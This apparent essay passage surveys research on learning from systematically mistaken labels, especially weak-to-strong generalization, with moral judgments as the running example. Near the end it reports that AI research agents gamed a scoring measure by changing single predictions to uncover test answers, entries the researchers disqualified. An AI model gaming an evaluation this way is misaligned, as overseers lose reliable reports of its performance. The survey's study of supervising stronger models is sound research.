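The network's output for a new image resembled the mix of labels on similar training images, and its answer was usually the most common of those labels. An image from a corrupted cluster resembles only wrongly labeled training images, so the network gets it wrong. Accuracy therefore falls to roughly the share of labels that are correct, and the student is no more accurate than its teacher. Drory and colleagues used early stopping to prevent memorization, so the network probably made these errors because it had learned a wrong general rule.

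The clusters are a harsher test than the omission example because every label in a corrupted cluster is wrong, while 20% of the labels on omissions are right. But a student that chooses the most common label would give the wrong answer in both cases.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated how much label noise a classifier can withstand before its accuracy collapses. With ten classes, the tipping point is 90% wrong labels if the mistakes are spread evenly, but only 50% if all the mistakes in each class go to the same wrong answer. The 50% figure holds for any number of classes. A moral question whose only possible answers are "wrong" and "acceptable" has just one incorrect answer, so its tipping point is always 50%.

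A further experiment used artificial data in which each example was a point on a plane, and the error rate varied with the point's position. Mistakes did the most harm when they were far from the boundaries between classes, among the examples that should have been easiest. They lowered accuracy significantly there even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Mistakes near a boundary did less damage. In moral terms, a mistake near a boundary is like a wrong verdict on a hard dilemma. The more harmful kind would be a confident wrong verdict on a case that ought to be clear, which is how later generations tend to describe the errors of earlier ones.

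The effect was weaker on real photographs. Oyen and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 either by class alone or according to how much each photograph resembled those of other classes. With 20% of the labels wrong, CleanLab, a method that tries to find and remove mislabeled examples, reached 88% to 89% accuracy in both conditions. With 40% wrong and two favored wrong answers per class, its accuracy was 86.3% when the noise depended only on the class and 84.3% when it depended on the photograph. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 86.3% and 78.3%, respectively.

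When 60% of the labels were wrong and a single wrong answer was favored, the order was reversed. CleanLab scored 21.7% under class-based noise and 32.1% under noise that varied with the photograph. This is probably because the class-based noise made the wrong label the most common one everywhere, while the uneven noise left some groups of photographs with mostly correct labels. Uneven error rates thus do harm only by making a wrong label the most common one for some kind of case, and they can prevent this for other cases.

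### Why agreement is a poor test of reliability

The student in the omission example treats all labels alike. If we know who gave each label, we can instead give more weight to reliable teachers, as Guan and colleagues did with the doctors. The standard way to do this without an answer key comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed estimating each labeler's accuracy along with the true answers. As Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, describe it, their model gives each labeler a hidden *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person turns each true answer into each possible label. The calculation runs in a loop:

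1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Score each labeler against the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to labelers with better scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

It may seem surprising that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Take three labelers who answer yes-or-no questions and are equally accurate whichever answer is true. Define a labeler's *edge* as twice their accuracy minus one, so that 90% accuracy is an edge of 0.8 and coin-tossing is an edge of 0. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, a little algebra gives

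2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = edge of the first × edge of the second

Suppose that labelers A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges (accuracy minus error rate) are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, and none of them require knowing the correct answers.

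But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. The labelers would agree at exactly the same rates if they were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To choose between the two solutions, one has to assume that the labelers are right on the whole.

The same ambiguity appears when a neural network estimates the confusion matrices. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, note that infinitely many combinations of labeler errors and true answers fit the labels perfectly. Their method chooses the combination that makes the labelers as unreliable as the data allow. They prove that it recovers the real confusion matrices if the labelers' average confusion matrix favors the correct answer. They also assume that labelers err independently and that a labeler's error rate does not depend on the image. Teachers could be right on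 average about each answer and still violate the last assumption, as those in the omission example do.

Suppose there are five of those teachers. Four call every omission acceptable, the fifth calls every omission wrong, and all five make random errors on 10% of ordinary cases. This matches the example, since 80% of the labels on omissions are wrong and the average accuracy is 79.5%. In the world where omissions are wrong, each of the four is right 76.5% of the time and the fifth is right 91.5% of the time. But the provisional answers follow the majority, so the method reverses the scores, giving each of the four about 91.5% and the fifth about 76.5%. In the next round, it gives the fifth less weight.

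Starting from the correct scores would not help. The method treats each verdict as independent evidence, so when four people who are each right 76.5% of the time agree, their verdicts count for odds of about 112 to 1. The dissenter's verdict counts for only about 11 to 1 on the other side, so the method would still favor the majority by roughly ten to one. The four verdicts on an omission are actually the same mistake repeated and should count as one piece of evidence at most, but the independence assumption prevents the method from accounting for this.

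If only one teacher in five had the prejudice, the method would give that teacher a low score and discard the prejudice, much as Guan and colleagues' weights reduce the influence of a doctor with odd habits. Later versions have the same limit. Dawson and Polikar mention GLAD, a model that also estimates how difficult each case is. GLAD could mark omissions as difficult, but difficulty only lowers a good labeler's accuracy toward one half, never below it.

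The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result often cited in favor of majority rule, has the same weakness. Suppose voters err independently given the truth, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

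In the first world, the majority of a large crowd of teachers from the omission example would be right on 85% of cases, and adding teachers would not raise that figure. Someone who knew only that the teachers were 79.5% accurate might expect the majority to be almost always right, but their errors are not independent across the whole set of cases, because an omission makes most of them err together. Among omissions alone, the errors are independent (in the version where each label has its own 80% chance of being wrong), but each teacher is right only 20% of the time, so adding teachers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

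### Separating values from mistakes

Learning more about the teachers might help to tell the two worlds apart. Perhaps their conduct over a lifetime would show whether they really care about the difference between acts and omissions, or care only about harm and overlook it when nobody acts. Research on inferring people's goals from their behavior covers a general form of this problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a *reward function* R, which specifies what the person values, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behavior, with whatever biases and limitations the person has. The person's behavior is p(R). They ask whether an observer who knows this behavior completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, can work out R.

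The observer can't, because any reward function at all fits the behavior if one chooses the planner to match. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three extreme examples:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behavior regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and plans as badly as possible.

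All three predict the same behavior, so observing more of it would not help us choose between them. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and show that their three examples are about as simple as any pair that fits. According to Armstrong, this means the simplest accounts of human behavior tend to imply that every decision in our lives was the best we could have made. Such an account of moral labels would leave no errors to correct.

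They also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for something, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal and open to challenge. Human behavior is complicated, so the shortest program that produces it may also be long, and might contain a recognizable set of values and biases. The same reasoning also seems to imply that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, which few physicists would accept.

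A second result does not depend on this step. If a planner and reward function fit a person's behavior, so does the pair with both reversed, in which the person has the opposite values and acts against them. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to infer a person's actual values rather than their exact opposite. The three labelers above posed the same problem, because their agreement rates fit accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% just as well as 10%, 20% and 30%.

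Asking teachers about their own mistakes provides useful evidence but does not avoid the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values and rationality change with things as trivial as the order of the questions, so someone still has to decide which answers to trust.

In a 2015 essay, Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argues that doing better than people requires a separate account of which parts of their behavior are mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes, so making the model more accurate, the usual aim in machine learning, is not enough. Christiano calls the account of mistakes "the main affair." He considers the problem far from solved even in an "easy" version with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations.

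Christiano observes that most existing accounts treat mistakes as random noise around good decisions. Goldberg's formulas for the clinical psychologists did this too. Christiano grants that this simple account can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or setting policy.

### Could modest assumptions be enough?

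Still, people often judge that someone has made a mistake, and they often agree. When a student misses a deadline, for example, most people assume the student didn't want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable. They hope that a minimal set of them, combined with enough data, would show what people want.

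*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this hope in simulation. Its artificial agents moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each kind of agent also had a version that made random errors, which brought the total to twelve types. A neural network had to infer the rewards and penalties from 8,000 demonstrations, without being told how the agents were biased.

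The learning methods all assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. One version of the network was also given the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, which resembles having labels one can trust. Another version was not given the true rewards, but started from a model of a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward one could collect by acting on the inferred goals, averaged over the twelve types of agent.

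| What the network assumed or knew | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Agents plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Agents plan well apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Biases learned, with the true rewards known for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Biases learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The reply therefore has some support. Learning the agents' biases worked better than assuming they had no biases or random ones, and it did not require a list of biases in advance. But it depended heavily on the assumption that the agents were close to rational. As the last two rows show, without that assumption the same network with the same demonstrations learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted.

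Shah and colleagues judge that the loss from using a neural network outweighs the benefit of learning biases. With a perfect agent, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the network. Better networks might close that gap. The more serious limitation for moral questions is that their agents had the same bias on every task. They call this a very strong assumption and note that people probably have different biases in different domains.

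In the omission example, the assumptions that helped in the grid lead to opposite conclusions. If we assume that the teachers are close to right, we should prefer the world in which they are 88.5% accurate to the one in which they are 79.5% accurate, and conclude that the majority is right about omissions. If we assume instead that the teachers care about harm in the same way in every case, we should conclude that the majority's leniency toward omissions is a mistake. To apply the second assumption, someone has to decide whether letting a person come to harm is relevantly similar to harming them, which is the moral question the labels were supposed to answer.

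## How far do strong models exceed weak supervisors?

In most of the experiments so far, the student learned about its task only from the labels. But a large language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text before it is given any labels. If it has learned more about a subject than its teacher has, it might be able to reject the teacher's mistakes, even ones that follow a pattern. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this by training large language models on labels from much smaller ones. The small models stood in for people, because the researchers wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

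### The experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a dataset with known answers, divide it in half, and *fine-tune* a small model on the first half with correct labels. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from general text.) This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the second half. Its labels are usually probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
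3. Fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is called the strong ceiling.
5. Test all three models on new examples.

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

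PGR doesn't show which mistakes the student has dropped. In the omission example, if the majority is wrong and the ceiling is 100%, the student's rise from 79.5% to 85% gives a PGR of 5.5/20.5, or about 27%, even though it gets every omission wrong.

Averaging can't explain a positive PGR in this experiment. The weak supervisor is a single model that always gives the same answer to the same case, so its mistakes depend on the features of the case. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training should lead the student to copy the supervisor exactly, which would give a PGR of zero. Any gain has to come from the student. They attribute it to the strong model's earlier training, which already gave it a good grasp of the task, so the weak labels only need to draw out that knowledge.

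### Results by task

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | What a correct label records | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | The dataset's official answer to a two-way question | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
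| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets but less of it in chess, where some large students trained by very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Chess results improved when Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labeled its data. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference data.

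Preference data is the closest of the three to human value judgments, and it had the worst results. OpenAI trains ChatGPT using *reward models*, which learn from such data to predict how people would rate a reply. Burns and colleagues leave open why the results were so much worse for preferences than for the language tasks.

Random disagreement among the people who labeled the test set can't be the whole reason. By the earlier formula for measured accuracy, random label flips shrink both differences in the PGR by the same factor, which cancels. A mistake that most raters share would not cancel, because it would be marked as correct and a student that corrected it would lose points.

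Two changes together raised the PGR on preference data to between 30% and 40%. The first was to train the student beforehand on the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The second was to stop training when the student was most accurate. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because they needed the correct labels to know when to stop.

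Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before completing a single pass through the data, because they were learning the supervisor's mistakes as general rules. On the language tasks, stopping training when the students performed best would have added 15 points to the performance gap recovered (PGR), compared with training to the end. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, which surprised Burns and colleagues because larger models have more capacity to learn those mistakes.

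### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

To reduce imitation, Burns and colleagues changed the penalty that training tries to minimize. They call the addition an *auxiliary confidence loss*:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own verdict)

CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual penalty, which is large when the student gives a low probability to the target answer. The student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The number α sets how much that verdict counts. An equivalent description is that the student trains on a blended label:

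target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the weak supervisor gives a 40% probability that an answer is correct, and the student leans toward "correct." With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training pushes the student further toward "correct." Even if the supervisor gave a probability of 0%, the target would be 0.75. Burns and colleagues used this value of α for their largest students and 0.5 for the others, raising it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training. The student can therefore learn the task from the supervisor's labels before its own predictions begin to outweigh them.

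With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The method strengthens whatever the student already leans toward, so it helps only if those leanings are more accurate than the labels. It also uses the proportion of answers that are 1. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half the answers were 1, and they set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's verdicts would be too. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions. If a supervisor called too many acts acceptable, that estimate would carry the mistake over to the student.

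Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about people supervising stronger models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may imitate a human supervisor more easily than the strong models in the experiments imitated a small model. Those strong models had also probably seen human answers to similar questions in their earlier training, while knowledge beyond the human level would not be available in the same way. Both concerns apply to moral labels, because a language model has read many human moral opinions, including mistaken ones, but would have far fewer verdicts that correct mistakes nearly everyone makes.

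An experiment with images partly answers the second concern. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, with accuracies of 54.9% for AlexNet, 66.8% for the student and 74.5% for the ceiling, which is a PGR of about 61%. The student had learned which images resemble one another without learning from human answers to these questions, and the correct classes follow those resemblances closely.

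### The results on moral tasks

Four of the 22 language datasets came from ETHICS: justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. Burns and colleagues plotted the results for every dataset but replaced the names with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell from the plots how the students did on ETHICS.

One of their side experiments compared fine-tuning with *prompting* on seven tasks, including justice, deontology and virtue. In prompting, a model gets instructions and perhaps a few solved examples but no further training. With five correctly solved examples, the largest models did about as well as fine-tuned ones on many of the tasks. This suggests that the largest models already had most of the knowledge they needed, though the published figures are averages over all seven tasks.

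EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. It measured performance by *ROC AUC*, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The student outperformed its supervisor on 21 datasets. EleutherAI excluded four others, three of them from ETHICS, because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap between supervisor and ceiling for the student to recover.

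These near-perfect scores are odd for such a small supervisor. When *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, the models of the time scored well below perfect. Scoring may explain part of the difference. On justice, deontology and virtue, the original test gives credit only if the model classifies a whole group of related examples correctly, so random guessing on deontology would succeed just 6.25% of the time. A flaw in the data may also have contributed. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) notes that the pairs of situations in the utilitarianism test are stored in order, and reports shuffling them before use. Without shuffling, a model could score perfectly by learning which position holds the better situation. EleutherAI does not say whether this happened in its experiment.

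Even a clear success on ETHICS would not show that a student had corrected people's moral mistakes. The "correct" labels are judgments that crowd workers agreed on, so a PGR of 100% would mean that the student matched those judgments as well as if it had been trained on them directly. The experiment can show whether a strong model recovers the human consensus from a weaker model's flawed labels, but not whether it improves on that consensus.

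EleutherAI also tested the confidence loss. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. EleutherAI had expected little effect for models of this size, given the results Burns and colleagues reported. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this did not help consistently. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model generalizes in the desired direction, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

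*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used tasks closer to practical questions of value. Its models were from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 generation, tiny by current standards.

In the safety task, models had to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The weak supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, for a PGR of 18%. When Ye and colleagues combined the votes of several weak supervisors, the student's score rose to 0.754, but the supervisors improved more, so the PGR fell slightly to 17%. The two existing collections that supplied the unsafe requests had too few safe ones, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write some. A model could therefore do well partly by recognizing ChatGPT's style.

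In the toxicity task, models had to continue a text without becoming offensive. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 37%, but 37% is the share of the gap that remained. By their own formula, the student recovered 0.037 of 0.059, or 63%. The Perspective API, an automated tool, scored the toxicity, so a student that departed from the tool's standard for good reasons would have scored worse.

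In the legal task, models judged whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question, with reference answers from a collection called LegalBench. The student again did better than its supervisor, but this task tests reading comprehension more than moral judgment. In all three tasks, the answers treated as correct came from an existing dataset, a chatbot or an automated tool.

*Generalizing Trust* (2025) studied whether fairness, robustness and privacy carry over from weak to strong models. Fairness and robustness carried over much better when the researchers trained both models with an added term that favored the property. Privacy did not carry over. The researchers defined fairness in advance, so the strong models were not discovering a better standard than their teachers had.

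### When the student meets unfamiliar cases

Most of the experiments described so far tested models on the same kind of data used to train them. Moral progress often concerns cases unlike those people are used to judging, so it matters whether the gains persist when the test data differ from the training data.

Jeon and colleagues had the weak supervisor label unfamiliar material. They trained it on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with blur, noise and other damage. The student ended up less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of damage. On three collections with natural changes, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations and tissue images from new hospitals, the average PGR was only 1.8%.

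Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. It first trains the student only on cases where all the supervisors agree, then alternates between improving the student and giving more weight to supervisors whose labels fit the student's current predictions. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the method never used the correct answers. The average PGR on the three natural collections rose to between 16% and 19%, depending on the number of supervisors.

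RAVEN also helped with human preferences. It raised the PGR from about 22% to 59% when the weak models had learned which replies people found more helpful and then had to judge which were more harmless. GPT-4o judged the final replies, so the experiment used another model's opinion as the ground truth.

Like the older methods for weighting labelers, RAVEN depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake on an example, RAVEN treats it as an easy case and trains the student on it in the first stage. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their weak models, which mostly differed only in the random numbers used to set them up, may not capture the diversity of human annotators.

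In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained supervisors and students on preferences from one dataset, then tested them on another dataset about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one experiment, the student had a PGR of 123% on new examples from its own dataset, so it did better than the ceiling model. But on a second harmlessness dataset, it was no more accurate than its weak supervisor.

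The 123% figure also shows that weak-to-strong training does not always do as badly on preferences as it did in 2023. But the gaps between supervisor and ceiling model were small, which makes PGR unreliable. The student in that experiment was only about 3 points more accurate than its supervisor. In another experiment, a gain of 0.8 points produced a PGR of around 1,000%, because the ceiling model was less than a tenth of a point better than the supervisor.

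Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on weak labels was damaging the student's original general knowledge. They added a penalty for changing the student's internal processing too much, which usually helped. For one pair of helpfulness datasets, the student's advantage over its supervisor on the unfamiliar data rose from 0.6 to 4.4 points.

With ordinary weak-to-strong training, students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 points of this to the weak labels, and the rest would have occurred even with correct labels. The datasets differ in their questions, reply styles and instructions to annotators, so some of the loss may reflect different ideas about what counts as helpful or harmless.

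### Learning when to trust the teacher

Another approach is to discard the supervisor's bad labels before the student sees them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a weak label is correct. The network takes as input the weak model's internal activity when it answers, because this can contain signs of a mistake that don't show in the answer. Training the network requires *anchor labels*, which are labels trusted to be correct, but these can come from a different dataset. The student then trains only on the weak labels with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

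The table shows the accuracy of a student with 14 billion parameters and a supervisor with 0.6 billion. The world-knowledge figures are averages over five sets of multiple-choice questions.

| | World knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before fine-tuning | 79.4% | 0% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student trained on the most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
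| Student trained on the official answers | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On world knowledge, filtering the labels worked about as well as using the official answers, and on chess it worked better. On competition mathematics, it recovered around 90% of the improvement from correct labels.

The table also shows that PGR can be high even if the student learns nothing from the labels. On world knowledge, the student was already far more accurate than its supervisor before any fine-tuning, so the usual formula would have given it a PGR of 26.8/34.4, or 78%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning instead of from the supervisor's accuracy. A high PGR on a moral dataset could likewise reflect opinions the student had already absorbed from human writing, so one would need to test the student before fine-tuning as well.

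In chess, some of the supervisor's apparent mistakes were good moves. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to check the trusted moves that differed from the official answers, and it often rated them above the official ones. Replacing them with the official answers slightly lowered the student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles, which tended to be easier and to have correct labels. The researchers could detect flaws in the answer key because chess has an independent way to check moves, which moral questions lack.

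Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test their trust functions on moral tasks. The functions worked on new datasets with the same question format but did poorly when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A trust function also learns what counts as correct from its anchor labels, so if those labels contain a moral mistake, it will learn to trust labels that repeat it.

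The largest recent improvement in PGR on preference data came from research done by AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23% on a set of chat preferences. The copies reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

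One of their methods reached a PGR of 93%. It first searched the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a signal that distinguished better replies from worse ones. It then gave more weight to training examples where this signal matched the weak supervisor's label. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident verdicts that did not depend on which reply came first. Another method reached a PGR of 78%. It estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on different kinds of examples, and corrected the supervisor's labels by combining them with the student's predictions.

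The 97% figure needs some caution, because the systems could submit predictions for scoring against the test answers as often as they liked. Some gamed the measure, for example by changing one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. It also reports that on new subjects the best method achieved a PGR of 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding.

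Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using data about which replies people found helpful. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They traced the failure to the student's preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would have produced a stronger signal.

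## Which of a supervisor's errors does a stronger student drop, and which does it copy?

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this by taking datasets with known answers and flipping some of the labels themselves, always just enough to match the accuracy of a real weak supervisor. They compared six sets of labels:

- the weak supervisor's own labels
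- correct labels with random flips
- correct labels with flips on the longest questions
- correct labels with flips on the shortest questions
- correct labels with flips where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- correct labels with flips where the strong ceiling model was right and most confident

The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets, although all six had the same error rate. Students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training, because they could learn the correct pattern but not the mistakes. Students trained on the weak supervisor's labels eventually began to learn its mistakes, and those trained on flips of the longest questions learned the mistakes much faster. A language model can easily tell a long text from a short one, so it can quickly pick up the rule "reverse the answer if the question is long".

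In this comparison, flipping the labels on the longest questions makes the error easy to represent, but it also makes the wrong label the most common one for those questions. Either change could mislead a student.

### When copying is easy

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues directly controlled how well the student could copy its supervisor. They recorded a language model's internal values as it read science questions, then trained *linear probes*, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of these values and leave the language model unchanged. The supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the values. The student was a probe that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the values the supervisor couldn't use.

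| Labels the student learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's verdicts | Student little better than the supervisor |
| Correct labels, flipped at random to the same accuracy | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's verdicts, with random flips added | Student about as accurate as the supervisor without the flips |

The last row is probably closest to human judgment, where fatigue and distraction add random lapses to settled habits. The student dropped the lapses and copied the habits, much as Goldberg's formulas did with the clinical psychologists.

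In an extreme version, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated whether the weak supervisor thought the answer was correct. They then asked the student for its own view. The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The added sentence gave the student an easier way to match its training labels without taking away any of its knowledge.

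A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still represent the correct distinction internally. On a group of language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear probe on a strong model's internal activations, and the probe was right 72% of the time. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained the same way was right 78% of the time, close to the 82% the model reached when fine-tuned on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model, although extracting them still required correct labels to train the probe.

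### The part of an error that a student can represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical reason why students drop some errors and keep others. Suppose teachers rate how wrong an act is on a numerical scale, and define a teacher's error as the average squared difference between the teacher's ratings and the correct ones. The student can learn only certain ways of rating cases, and training picks the one closest to the teacher's ratings. If the correct ratings are among those the student can learn, then

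student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's ratings and the teacher's after training. The student improves on its teacher by at least this amount.

Geometry explains why the student drops some of the teacher's errors and copies others. Each possible way of rating the cases can be treated as a point, with squared distance between points as the error. In the simplest case, the ratings the student can learn form a flat surface, with the correct ratings on it and the teacher's ratings above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface nearest the teacher's ratings. The student's, teacher's and correct ratings then form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the teacher's error equals the student's error plus the misfit, which is the squared distance between the student's ratings and the teacher's.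 The student copies the part of the teacher's error that lies along the surface and drops the part at right angles to it.

A small example shows how much the split matters. Let *h* be +1 if an act did serious harm and −1 if it did not. Let *t* be +1 if the accused belongs to an unpopular group and −1 otherwise. Assume all four combinations are equally common, the correct rating is 3*h*, and the student can detect harm but not group membership.

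| Teacher's rating | Teacher's error | Inherited part | Filtered part | Student learns | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4*h* + 2*t* | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4*h* | 1 |
| 5*h* + *t* | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5*h* | 4 |

Both teachers exaggerate the importance of harm and are prejudiced against the group. They are equally inaccurate, but the teacher with the stronger prejudice produces the better student, because the student cannot detect group membership and so cannot copy the prejudice. A more capable student that could detect it would copy either teacher exactly and have an error of 5. The student's gain in this model therefore depends on a limitation that a language model usually won't have, because it can usually tell from the description of a case who is accused.

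Hiding the group from the student doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose *h* and *t* matched in three quarters of the training cases, so that members of the unpopular group were more often accused of harmful acts. The first teacher's student would then learn 5*h* instead of 4*h*, because its weight on harm would include some of the teacher's prejudice. Its error would be 4 instead of 1.

The result of Charikar and colleagues rests on four assumptions:

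- The measure of error is the squared difference.
- The set of ratings the student can learn is *convex*, meaning that any blend of two ratings it can learn is also one it can learn. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network.
- The student can represent the correct ratings.
- Training finds the best possible match to the teacher's ratings across all cases, as if the student had unlimited data.

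They also prove a version without the last two assumptions, but with added error terms that shrink as the student can better represent the truth and as the number of labels grows. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result to classification, with a further error term when the set isn't convex.

Measuring misfit, or how far a student departs from its teachers' labels, doesn't require correct labels. In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, misfit closely predicted the student's gain. But a model that departs from the moral labels it was trained on has not necessarily improved morally. If it cannot represent the truth, it may depart from its teachers because it failed to follow them where they were right.

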